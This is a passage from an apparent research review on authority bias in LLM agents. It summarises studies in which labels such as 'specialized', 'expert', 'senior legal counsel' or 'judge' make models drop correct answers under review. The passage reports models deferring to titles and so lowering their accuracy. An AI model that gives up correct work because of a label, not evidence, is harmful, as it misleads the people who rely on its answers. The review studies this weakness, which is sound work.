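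These figures suggest that deleting the word "specialized" from the prompt would make GPT-4o-mini and Llama more accurate, leave Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral about the same, and make Gemini 2.0 Flash less accurate. Counting reversals would mislead a builder about at least Claude Sonnet 4, where the label increases reversals without changing accuracy.

The other models fell short of their break-even ratio with either source. Claude Sonnet 4 needed a ratio of 5.8 but reached only 1.1 with the expert, so it was hardly more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Over all five models, 1,322 of the 1,887 reversals after expert disagreement (70%) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. That share would have been higher if the models had reversed at random, because more than 80% of their first answers were right. The models were therefore selective about which answers they changed, but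 they started with so many right answers that the reversals still lowered their overall accuracy.

### The same argument from both sources

A real reviewer usually gives a reason. In their cleanest test, Tang and Lin gave the anonymous source and the expert the same two-sentence argument and removed all filler, so the two prompts differed only in the sentence about specialisation.

For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote one argument for "yes" and one for "no". Its first attempts to defend wrong answers often reverted to the right one, so Tang and Lin instructed it to begin with the assigned answer and defend it. They kept the 998 of 1,000 arguments that began with that answer. Each model tested saw the argument against its own first answer, on up to 250 questions. Tang and Lin first tested three proprietary models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), then four newer models in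 September 2026.

| Model | Label effect on reversal | Label effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.6 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | +2.0 | −1.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.4 | −1.6 |

The label's effect on reversals is clear in each of the first three models. None of the four newer models shows a significant effect by itself, but all four estimates are positive. They average +2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3), or about five extra reversals in 250 questions. The evidence for an effect on accuracy is weaker. Every estimate is negative, but only GPT-4o-mini's interval excludes zero.

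This comparison is the best evidence that the label itself makes models give way, because little else could explain the difference. With a reasoned objection, the expert label changes the outcome on roughly one question in twenty for the older models and one in fifty for the newer ones.

When the source gave only its answer, the newer models differed more. GPT-5.6-terra reversed its answer on 6.8% of questions when the source was anonymous and 13.6% when it was labeled an expert, much like GPT-4o-mini, and it was 8.8 points less accurate after the expert's objection. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely reversed (3.6% and 2.8%). It was the only model to pass its break-even ratio, but only by one question, since it corrected four wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong. These runs used filler and a smaller set of questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of the main five.

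### Adding an argument to the expert's answer

Tang and Lin also compared an expert who gives only an answer with one who gives the answer and an argument. Adding the argument raised the reversal rate in all five older models tested, by between 12.7 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 35.6 points (Llama-3.3-70B, from 7.9% to 43.4%). Llama-3.3-70B ended 28.4 points less accurate than it began. The increase in reversals is far larger than any label effect in the study.

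They warn that those numbers don't isolate the effect of an argument. This test padded prompts to a target length, and a prompt with an argument needs less filler, so the amount of filler changed along with the argument. They take the result as a sign that tests with bare answers can understate the problem.

In the four newer models, by contrast, the argument changed reversal rates by between −3.2 and +4.0 points, and none of the changes was significant. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the arguments, and the newer models may be better at recognizing weak ones. Arguments by a stronger writer might have had more effect.

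### GPT-4o-mini's losses, question by question

The 19.7-point drop in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy comes from the test with identical arguments and no filler. Tang and Lin had 244 questions left after excluding a few with incomplete excerpts.

GPT-4o-mini got 224 of these right at first (91.8%) and 20 wrong. After the expert's argued objection, it changed 62 of the 224 right answers to wrong ones (27.7%) and corrected 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70.0%). Its score fell to 176, or 72.1%.

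The label accounts for 12 of the 48 questions lost. With the same argument from an anonymous assistant, GPT-4o-mini would have ended with 188 right answers, 36 fewer than it started with. So three quarters of the loss came from the argued objection and any drift that would have happened without an objection. This test had no neutral pass to measure that drift.

The break-even rule can also say how bad an author has to be before review helps. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), which studies the repair of answers to financial questions, solves it for the share of wrong answers. Revision pays only if that share is at least

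*h* / (*h* + *b*).

For GPT-4o-mini's rates, this is 27.7 / (27.7 + 70.0), or about 28%. Its actual share of wrong answers was 8%. This version is convenient for a builder who roughly knows how often the author is wrong.

The rule also applies beyond yes/no questions. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derived it some months before Tang and Lin for any task with the same pass/fail test before and after revision, such as a set of unit tests for code. Reitich notes that at 95% initial accuracy, even correcting every wrong answer can't make up for breaking more than one in 19 right answers.

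One of Reitich's examples involves no titles. Two models each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again with the other's worked solutions in view. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% with Mistral's solutions, as it corrected 32 wrong answers but got 114 previously correct ones wrong. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% with Llama's solutions, as it corrected 263 answers and got 10 previously correct ones wrong. The results differed partly because Llama saw a weaker model's solutions and Mistral saw a stronger one's.

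Tang and Lin's source objects to everything, while the automatic checker in *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) flags only suspect answers, which a model then tries again. The paper's results show that an accurate reviewer is not enough if the model can't fix the errors the reviewer finds. The checker flagged 540 answers, and 473 of them (87.6%) were wrong. The model repaired only 58 of those and broke 50 of the 67 right answers that the checker had flagged by mistake, for a net gain of eight questions. At those repair and damage rates, about 86% of the flags have to be correct just to break even.

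### What the label is compared with

Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source to compare with. Tang and Lin tried two other descriptions of the assistant for this purpose.

The first gave the assistant a detail irrelevant to its competence, that someone had queried it in a separate session earlier that day. GPT-4o-mini reversed on 3.0% of questions when the source had no description, 4.4% with the irrelevant detail and 7.4% with the specialisation. For GPT-5.6-terra, the rates were 6.8%, 10.0% and 13.6%. The specialist label produced more reversals than the irrelevant detail in both models (by 3.0 and 3.6 points), but a third to a half of its apparent effect came from adding any sentence about the source, or from the accompanying change in filler. In the other five models tested, the difference between the specialist label and the irrelevant detail was too small to separate from chance.

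The second description said that the assistant had no special expertise in the field. On a subset of the main questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed on 8.1% for this source, 19.3% for the anonymous one and 21.9% for the specialist. Denying expertise changed its reversal rate much more than claiming expertise did. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 7.0%, 10.4% and 18.6%. Author models therefore give an unlabelled reviewer different amounts of weight, and this difference in baseline may explain part of the variation in label effects between models.

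Another control tests whether the expert label makes models defer more in general or only when the source disagrees with their first answer. When the source agrees, deferring means keeping that answer. Tang and Lin therefore add the label's effect on reversals under disagreement to its effect on reversals under agreement. If the label increases deference equally in both cases, it raises reversals under disagreement and lowers them by the same amount under agreement, so the sum is zero.

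For Llama-3.1-8B, the expert label had roughly equal and opposite effects. It raised reversals by 8.0 points when the source disagreed and lowered them by 10.2 points when the source agreed, for a sum of −2.2, which is within the range of chance. The two effects were +4.4 and 0.0 for GPT-4o-mini and +2.4 and −0.2 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the label made a difference for these models only when the source disagreed. But a model that seldom reverses its answer after agreement has little room to do so less often, so an effect near zero in that condition may not mean much.

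### Other attempts to separate the speaker from the statement

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had models answer a multiple-choice question, then showed them six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. When the lines named no source ("The answer is B"), six small open models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check.

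Attributing the lines to a panel of expert professors raised the figure to 79.4%, while labels such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" lowered it to 57.4%. When the experts were right, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected also rose, from 63.1% to 78.4%. Much as in Tang and Lin's results, most of the change comes from the contradiction, and the expert label adds a smaller amount. The percentages are far higher than Tang and Lin's, probably because Hu and Qu repeated the claim six times, chose the wrong answer that each model already found most plausible, and tested only models with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

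*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave three models wrong messages attributed to a teammate, a tool or no stated source, and found no statistically detectable difference in how often the models reversed their answers. One model reversed only three to six times per condition, so a small effect there could have gone unnoticed. None of these labels implies expertise, so the word "specialized" could still have an effect. The result does suggest that naming a message's source has little effect if the name doesn't indicate how good the source is.

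### From a specialised assistant to a senior reviewer

The word "specialized" describes competence in a subject. "Senior reviewer" also implies rank and names a role whose job is to find fault. Tang and Lin did not test that wording, and the source they describe is always "another assistant", a peer. Their result shows that a short description of the source can change an author's decision, but it does not show how much a reviewer's title would change it.

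Tang and Lin point out that a rational agent should give an expert more weight if the label is evidence of reliability. In their audit it wasn't, because the specialist always took the opposite side from the model and so was right only when the model had been wrong, which was 10% to 17% of the time. A real specialist would presumably do better, so the accuracy losses describe what happens when the label is misleading. The effect on reversal doesn't depend on the specialist's accuracy in the same way, because the model had no information about how the experimenters had chosen the objection.

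Yes/no answers also make it unusually easy to give way, because the model only has to change one word and there is only one other answer. An agent that wrote a Python function can instead run the code, accept half of the objection or ask the reviewer for a failing input. In Tang and Lin's test, the source speaks once and the model decides, so there is no chance to argue back. A test with a single objection also can't measure what Choi and colleagues found over twelve turns, where much of a titled agent's influence came from its refusal to change its position.

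The test without filler also differs from ordinary review, where an author agent normally has its own work in front of it. The prompt didn't include the model's first answer as its own earlier turn, and the experimenters used that answer only to decide which side the source would take. The model was therefore making a fresh decision with someone else's opinion in view, and the "reversal" is a difference between two separate decisions.

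Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. With no earlier turn in the prompt, a note saying that another participant had given a different answer made the model abandon 27.6% of its right answers. Showing the model its own worked answer first cut the effect of the note by 22.3 points, or by 16.3 points when the note also contained a false argument. The same worked answer protected the model about equally well when it was presented as another participant's solution, so the protection seems to come mostly from the text rather than from the model having written it.

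But when the model's first answer was wrong and the note was right, it corrected itself only 23.3% of the time with the earlier turn, compared with 80.2% without it. Tang and Lin's setup may therefore exaggerate both how readily a working author abandons a correct loop and how readily it accepts a valid bug report.

Ni's source in that part of the experiment had no title, so the result doesn't show whether the label effect shrinks too. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) partly answer this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, where they kept the model's first answer in the chat history and then showed it the opinions of six peers. When the peers were divided, the models gave up 15.6% of their right answers if no peer had a title and 20.6% if one had a title such as "team leader". A label effect of about five percentage points can evidently persist when the first answer is visible, at least in four open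 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The last difficulty is the age of the models. The main five date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have already replaced the four newer ones. Ni was using Claude Opus 5.5 to write test materials a month before Tang and Lin's paper. The label effect was smaller in the newer models when the source gave an argument, but this is no reason to expect it to disappear. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models from several developers on trivia questions, with a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". Seven of them gave up between 45% and 88% of their right answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in errors. The seven included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, also recent commercial models, so being recent was not enough to protect a model.

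## Expert, senior and judge: which titles carry weight

"Expert" implies knowledge, "judge" implies a right to decide, and "senior" implies rank or long service, so they may well affect an author agent differently. The social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven made similar distinctions in 1959 when they classified the sources of power one person can have over another. Choi and colleagues used this scheme to choose the titles for the experiments on text-quality judgements.

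They took three of French and Raven's five kinds of power. Someone has legitimate power over you if you accept their right to direct you and feel obliged to comply. Referent power comes from respecting a person and wanting to be like them. Expert power comes from believing that the person knows more than you do. They left out reward and coercive power, which depend on being able to give or withhold something, as a reviewer with structural authority can.

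An author agent may abandon a correct loop because it defers to the reviewer's right to decide or because it assumes the reviewer knows Python. The two cases may look the same in a log, but changing the reviewer's title should help tell them apart. If the author is deferring to knowledge, "Expert" should sway it more than "Judge".

### Nine titles in ChatEval

Choi and colleagues picked three titles for each kind of power: judge, foreman and management for legitimate power; supervisor, leader and mentor for referent power; and specialist, expert and attorney for expert power. Some of these groupings are debatable. A supervisor also has a formal position, so the title could equally represent legitimate power.

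The experiments used ChatEval, an existing framework in which agents discuss two pieces of writing and decide which is better. One agent was always named "General Public", and the other had one of the nine titles. Apart from the name, both received the same role description, which told them that they were referees and should think critically. It did not specify the Judge's powers or the Expert's field.

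General Public spoke first, and the agents then took turns until each had spoken six times. At set points, Choi and colleagues asked an agent to score both texts out of ten. The agent's verdict was the text it scored higher, or a tie if the scores were equal. The researchers kept the scores out of the conversation so that neither agent could see them.

Their measure, *A*ₜ, is the share of text pairs on which General Public's verdict at turn *t* matches the titled agent's verdict at turn 2. The titled agent's verdict stays fixed as the reference, and General Public's verdict comes from turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. Since General Public has not yet heard from the other agent at turn 1, a rise from *A*₁ to *A*₄ means that it has moved towards the titled agent's opening view. Choi and colleagues define authority bias as this rise. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would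 happen by luck. If *e* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The experiments used 80 text pairs from the FairEval dataset and 60 from Topical-Chat, and ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Three other models were tried, but they began repeating themselves in long conversations. In the free-form experiment, the agents wrote their own messages. Agreement usually rose by turn 4 and changed little afterwards.

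Choi and colleagues conclude that legitimate titles have less influence than the other two groups in both models. Their published agreement rates support this only for GPT-4o. The table gives the average rise from turn 1 to turn 4, in percentage points, calculated from those rates.

| Model and dataset | Judge, foreman, management | Supervisor, leader, mentor | Specialist, expert, attorney |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
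| GPT-4o, FairEval | +1.6 | +8.4 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | +10.0 | +18.3 | +14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | +10.4 | +11.7 | +10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | +10.6 | +9.4 | +8.3 |

For GPT-4o on FairEval, the paper's own averages are 2.8, 7.5 and 7.2, which give the same order. With DeepSeek R1, the three groups are about equal on FairEval, and the legitimate titles are slightly ahead on Topical-Chat.

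Even for GPT-4o, the Judge's figure on FairEval is low because the Judge had few chances to change General Public's verdict. The Judge took a side on 71 of the 80 pairs, and General Public had already given the same verdict on 68 of those.

### Ties moved nobody

GPT-4o agents with titles called a tie in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the title and dataset, while DeepSeek R1 agents with titles did so in at most 6%. On FairEval, when a GPT-4o agent with any of the nine titles had called a tie, the General Public agent's own verdict at turn 4 was never a tie.

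Choi and colleagues infer that a title has influence only when its holder takes a clear position. That is plausible, but the Topical-Chat results suggest a simpler explanation may also apply. Discussing two texts at length probably pushes a model towards preferring one of them, whoever its partner is. In those results, General Public often began with a tie itself. When paired with the Judge, for example, it matched 63.6% of the Judge's ties at turn 1 but only 9.1% at turn 4, so it was abandoning a verdict that the Judge shared.

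### The same conversation under a new name

In the free-form experiment, an agent labelled "Expert" may write better arguments than one labelled "Foreman", so Choi and colleagues ran a second experiment with fixed text. They took conversations between two General Public agents, changed only the second speaker's name to one of the nine titles, and collected the verdicts again. In the control, the second speaker was still General Public.

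With GPT-4o on FairEval, agreement between the two untitled agents in the control rose from 91.3% at turn 1 to 98.8% at turn 4. The paper's definition counts this 7.5-point rise as authority bias, although neither agent had any authority. When the second speaker was a "Judge", agreement rose 8.7 points, from 53.8% to 62.5%. That exceeds the rise without a title by one pair of texts out of 80. With "Expert", agreement rose 5.0 points, which is two pairs fewer than with no title.

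Comparing the rises is still a bit unfair to the titles, because the two conditions start so far apart. The untitled agents disagreed on only seven pairs at the start, and General Public came to agree on six of them. With the Judge there were 37 disagreements, and the net gain in agreement was seven pairs. Ties are again responsible for General Public's apparent resistance to the Judge. Choi and colleagues publish the agreement rates separately for ties and clear verdicts, so we can work out the counts.

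| Second speaker's name | Ties called, out of 80 | Clear verdicts that General Public did not share at turn 1 | Still not shared at turn 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Foreman | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| Management | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Supervisor | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Leader | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| Mentor | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Specialist | 28 | 7 | 1 |
| Expert | 24 | 9 | 0 |
| Attorney | 18 | 10 | 1 |

(The Judge's published agreement rates after ties, 96.8% and 32.2%, fit the totals only if the decimal point moves one place to the left.)

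General Public adopted the titled agent's position in 61 of the 67 disagreements in the table (91%), compared with six of seven for the untitled control. Legitimate titles did no worse than the others, with 22 of 23. So for GPT-4o on this dataset, there is no sign that titles increased deference or that some titles carried more weight than others. There was also very little room for either effect, since General Public already sided with an untitled partner almost every time.

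Results for the other three combinations of model and dataset are less clear. With GPT-4o on Topical-Chat, agreement rose by 3.3 points for the untitled pair and 26.6 points for "Attorney", but fell by 5.0 points for "Expert", although the two titles should have the same kind of power. DeepSeek R1 gives the best evidence of an added effect. On Topical-Chat, the untitled pair reached 91.7% agreement at turn 4 and the titled pairs 95.0% to 98.3%, a difference of two to four text pairs out of 60.

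The control fits Choi and colleagues' main explanation, that titled agents hold their positions, better than it fits their ranking of the titles. When the second speaker gets a title, the large change is a drop in agreement at turn 1. That drop comes from a change in the titled agent's verdict, because General Public gave its verdict before the other agent spoke. Choi and colleagues report no significance tests.

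### From first-year student to physician

Questions with right answers can test the effect of rank more precisely than the ChatEval texts, which have none. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Expert*, gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Some prompts included an endorsement, a short statement that a specified kind of person thinks a certain option is right. The endorsed option was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong.

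Each field had four ranks of endorser:

- Mathematics: high schooler, undergraduate, graduate student, professor.
- Law: undergraduate law student, third-year law student, law clerk, senior legal counsel.
- Medicine: first-year medical student, third-year medical student, chief medical resident, board-certified physician.

Mammen and colleagues compared accuracy with each endorsement to accuracy with none. They also measured entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on one option, so lower entropy means more confidence. The table lists the four ranks from lowest to highest and shows how many points accuracy changed when the endorsed answer was wrong.

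| Model and dataset | Accuracy with no endorsement | Lowest rank | Second | Third | Highest rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, MedQA (medicine) | 69.5% | −1.3 | −3.0 | −9.7 | −37.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MedMCQA (medicine) | 55.4% | −0.9 | −7.2 | −8.1 | −26.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, MedQA (medicine) | 52.3% | +18.1 | +15.2 | +9.4 | −6.3 |
| Mistral-7B, AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 26.4% | −15.0 | −10.6 | −19.7 | −23.6 |
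| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 27.6% | −20.9 | −15.7 | −22.8 | −22.8 |

Rank makes a large difference in the medical rows. A first-year student's wrong answer barely affected Phi-4-Reasoning, but when the wrong answer came from a physician, the model's score fell from 69.5% to 31.6%. Most of that drop comes at the last step, from "Chief Medical Resident" to "Board-Certified Physician". Both titles describe a qualified doctor, so the models may be responding more to the phrase "board-certified" than to medical training.

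On the algebra questions, however, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B lost about as much accuracy with the "high schooler" label as with the "professor" label. The title may have made little difference because the model was guessing more or less at random to begin with, getting 27.6% right on questions with five options.

Law is the most extreme case, and the only one with "senior" in the title. Phi-4-Reasoning answered 49.9% of the law questions correctly on its own. It scored 99.0% when a senior legal counsel endorsed the right answer and 5.8% when the counsel endorsed a wrong one, so it gave the counsel's answer nearly every time. A wrong answer from an undergraduate law student lowered its score by 18.3 points, compared with 44.1 for the counsel.

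Confidence often rose as well, as measured by a drop in entropy. Phi-4-Reasoning's entropy fell by 0.107 after the law student's wrong answer and by 0.812 after the counsel's. Mistral-7B's fell by 0.450 after a high schooler's wrong answer in algebra and by 1.116 after a professor's. On MedQA, though, Phi-4-Reasoning's entropy fell by only 0.084 after the physician's wrong answer, despite a large loss of accuracy.

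Accuracy without an endorsement is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of a title. No model reached 70% on any of the four datasets without one, and on AQuA-RAT the range was 18.1% to 36.2%. Qwen-2.5-14B became more accurate when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, rising from 52.3% to 70.4%. The wrong endorsement can't have improved its medical knowledge. Perhaps the model gave unusable answers to the plain prompt, or perhaps it took the student's low rank as a clue that the endorsed option was wrong. It is safer to compare the lowest rank with the highest, because those prompts differ only in how they name the endorser. The higher rank lowered accuracy on MedQA by 36.6 points for Phi-4-Reasoning and 24.4 for Qwen-2.5-14B, but lowered DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy in algebra by only 1.9.

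Following the physician may be a reasonable policy. Phi-4-Reasoning gained 28.6 points on MedQA when the physician was right and lost 37.9 when the physician was wrong. If the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model gains on average from following any physician who is right more than 37.9 / (28.6 + 37.9) = 57% of the time. Real board-certified physicians are presumably right more often than that. An agent with "expert" in its prompt may not be, since it can be a copy of the same model with a different name.

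An endorsement also differs considerably from a review. The endorser gives an answer without a reason, and the model has not yet committed to anything, so it has no work of its own to defend and receives no criticism. All 11 models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. Mammen and colleagues also found that they could weaken the effect by editing the models' internal activations.

### Principals, head chefs and lead developers

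A title in a real team usually comes with a counterpart. A lead developer reviews a junior developer, for example, and the junior's prompt may well include this. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested 14 such pairs, including principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, editor-in-chief and associate editor, and lead developer and junior developer. They added short personal descriptions to the roles, and human annotators judged 96.5% of the pairs to be unequal in status.

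For the persuasion test, Vijjini and colleagues started with the first two turns of conversations from a dataset in which one speaker tries to change the other's mind on topics such as health or finance. Two agents then continued each conversation for up to 15 turns, with the persuader in the higher-status role in one condition and the lower-status role in the other. GPT-5 judged whether the listener had been persuaded, and its judgments matched those of human annotators in roughly 80% of a sample.

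High-status persuaders did better in all six models. The first three columns below show the main results, in percent and points, and the last shows the gap at turn 5 in the paper's turn-by-turn results.

| Model | Low-status persuader | High-status persuader | Gap | Gap at turn 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
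| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models are less susceptible to status. The last column weakens this conclusion. For Llama 3.1 70B, the two sets of results have the same low-status figure (16.9%), but the high-status figure is 18.5% in one and 22.5% in the other. If the second is correct, the 70B model has almost the same gap as the 8B model. The conclusion then depends on GPT-5 and a separate comparison, in which the gap shrank from 4.7 points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 1.8 in Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 4.1 to 3.3 between two sizes of Mistral. These results provide some evidence that size matters, but they don't establish a general rule.

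The six-point gap also doesn't isolate the effect of the title. Only the opening turns were the same across conditions, although a news account by Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, describes the Qwen result as the effect of a high-status agent making the same argument. After those turns, each agent wrote its own messages in character, and Vijjini told Dolan that a chatbot in the role of the boss "starts talking like a boss". The listener's role changed too, so the listener in the high-status condition was a subordinate. The gap could come from better arguments, a meeker listener, the title, or any mixture of the three.

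As in ChatEval, the influence came early. In most models the gap was largest at turn 5 and had shrunk a little by turn 15. In Qwen 2.5 7B it fell from 5.9 to 5.1 points. If a reviewer's title affects a long exchange with an author, the effect probably appears within the first few messages.

### "Expert"

There is much more evidence on "expert" and similar titles than on any other. Tang and Lin found a small effect for "specialized" with the argument held constant. Choi and colleagues found no consistent effect for "Expert" in fixed conversations, and Mammen and colleagues found large effects for "Board-Certified Physician" on small models that had no arguments to read.

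Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, help explain why the results vary so much. They told three small open models that an agent who disagreed with them was either "a tenured professor in this field" or an ordinary member of the public. They also described the agent's track record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown, and measured how far the odds shifted towards the agent's answer. Being a professor multiplied the odds by about 1.08 in Qwen3.5-9B, 1.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 in Gemma-4-E4B. A strong record in place of a poor one multiplied them by about 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description.

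A title like "professor" seems to work partly as a hint about reliability, which models can ignore when the prompt gives them better evidence. When the prompt gives an expert title but no track record, they have only the title to go on. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a simulated clinic where five agents handled a patient's case in turn and the third made a biased recommendation. The pipeline went from no errors to errors every time when the later agents' prompts highlighted the third agent's experience, although the prompts also warned that authorities may be wrong.

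### "Senior"

No study here tests "senior" by itself. Mammen and colleagues' "Senior Legal Counsel" had a strong effect on some models, but the closest title in their ranking was a different job, "Law Clerk". Showing what "senior" adds would require comparing the title with plain "Legal Counsel". Barkett's prompt paired "senior expert and team leader" with a sentence about whose judgment should prevail.

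Qu and colleagues drew titles at random from a list of five ("senior expert", "team leader", "research director", "department head" and "principal investigator") and published only the pooled result. When they raised the number of titled peers from one to five out of six, the rate at which models moved towards those peers' answer rose by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. The untitled peers always backed the opposite answer, however, so at least part of the increase came from the titled side growing from a minority of one to a majority of five.

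### "Judge"

Only Choi and colleagues tested "Judge" separately, and they got conflicting results in their two experiments. It was the weakest title in GPT-4o's free-form conversations, mostly because the Judge rarely disagreed with its partner. With fixed text, "Judge" won all nine of its disagreements, as "Expert" did. Vijjini and colleagues include a justice addressing a lawyer, but they report that pair only in an average with 13 others.

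The word "judge" poses a further difficulty because the software in many agent teams treats the judge's verdict as final. An author model may have seen enough prompts from such teams in training to expect this, and none of these tests measures how it behaves when the expectation is correct.

### Titles for reviewers

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closest to testing reviewers' titles on current models. Agents made an audit judgement, and then an external reviewer, a peer or a chief financial officer (CFO) challenged their estimate, with 72 trials per setting. In the eight settings that used GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models, the external reviewer never moved the agents detectably further than the peer did, and GPT-6 Astra did not move at all. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model, moved much further for the reviewer than for the peer, by 21.0 on a scale where its whole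 movement was 44.2. In six of the nine settings, the external reviewer clearly had more influence than the CFO, who has a more senior title but normally works for the company being audited. French and Raven's distinction would roughly predict this if expert power counts for more than legitimate power, although a CFO's motives are also easier to doubt.

Builders use or might use the titles "senior reviewer", "expert verifier", "critic", "code reviewer", "lead reviewer" and "meta-reviewer", but none of these studies isolates the effect of any of them. It would not be hard to run a test that repeats the off-by-one comparison under "Reviewer", "Senior Reviewer", "Expert Reviewer" and "Judge", then attaches the same names to a correct objection to a faulty loop.

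## What a title does to the agent that holds it

A title can also affect how the reviewer itself behaves. In Qiu and Gill's tests on pull requests (proposed changes to a code base), the reviewer's prompt begins "You are a senior software engineer performing a pull-request code review." The same prompt contains the reviewer's earlier exchange with the critic, so the reviewer sees its title when it decides whether to stand by a finding that the critic disputes. If the title makes the reviewer stand by its findings more often, the reviewer will win more disagreements, even against an agent that has never seen the title.

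### Trustworthiness and insistence

Choi and colleagues thought that most of a titled agent's influence came from this, but they did not measure it separately from the other agent's willingness to yield. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, did. They studied personas, meaning identities that a prompt assigns to an agent, and paired an agent that had a persona with a plain agent that had none. For a persona *p*, they defined two quantities:

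- trustworthiness, *T*(*p*): the share of cases in which the plain agent gives way to the agent with persona *p*
- insistence, *I*(*p*): one minus the share of cases in which the agent with persona *p* gives way to the plain agent

Each case started from two conflicting positions that Li and colleagues had generated in advance, so the persona could not change the opening arguments. In one task, the agents held different answers, one right and one wrong, to one of 455 graduate-level science questions, and each could revise its answer after reading the other's. In the other task, one agent tried to change the other's mind about one of 854 social or political claims. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

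The personas were genders and races, so the results are weak evidence about a label like "senior reviewer", but they show that a few words in a prompt can change both how much an agent is trusted and how insistent it is. The gap between the most and least trusted personas averaged 6.7 percentage points, and the gap between the most and least insistent averaged 4.7. When both agents had personas, the two effects seemed to add together. In DeepSeek-V3's persuasion task, the least insistent persona gave way to the most trusted one in 78.8% of cases, and the most insistent gave way to the least trusted in 71.8%.

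The same method would work for the off-by-one example. To measure trustworthiness, an experimenter tells the author that the objection comes from a "Senior Reviewer" and doesn't mention the title to the reviewer. To measure insistence, the experimenter puts "senior" in the reviewer's prompt only, has the author answer that `range(1, n + 1)` is correct, and counts how often the reviewer withdraws the objection.

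### A two-agent opinion model

A small model shows how much insistence could matter. Let *x* be the author's estimate of the probability that its loop is correct, and *y* the reviewer's. In each round the author moves a share *w* of the way towards the reviewer, and the reviewer moves a share *v* of the way towards the author:

*x*′ = *x* + *w*(*y* − *x*)

*y*′ = *y* + *v*(*x* − *y*)

Here *w* plays the part of the reviewer's trustworthiness, and a low *v* means an insistent reviewer. The gap between the two opinions shrinks by a factor of 1 − *w* − *v* each round, so they eventually meet (as long as *w* + *v* is above 0 and below 2). To find out where, note that *vx* + *wy* never changes. The author's move adds *vw*(*y* − *x*) to it, and the reviewer's move takes the same amount away. When the opinions meet, their common value must therefore be

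(*v* × author's first opinion + *w* × reviewer's first opinion) / (*w* + *v*).

The reviewer's weight in the outcome is *w*/(*w* + *v*). Suppose the author starts at 0.9 and the reviewer at 0.1.

| | *w* | *v* | Reviewer's final weight | Author after one round | Final shared opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal agents | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| More insistent reviewer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
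| More trusted reviewer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The author trusts the insistent reviewer as much as it trusts the equal one, and moves the same share of the remaining gap each time. It still ends up thinking that its correct loop is probably wrong, because the reviewer hardly moves toward the author's view. The outcome depends only on the ratio of *w* to *v*. To get the same weight of 0.75 through trust alone, *w* would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

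After one round the author is at 0.66 in both of the first two rows, so a test with a single objection, such as Tang and Lin's, does not detect the effect of insistence. Insistence can only have an effect when the reviewer gets a reply, so it has none in a workflow where the reviewer comments once and gets no reply.

### Stubborn agents in real debates

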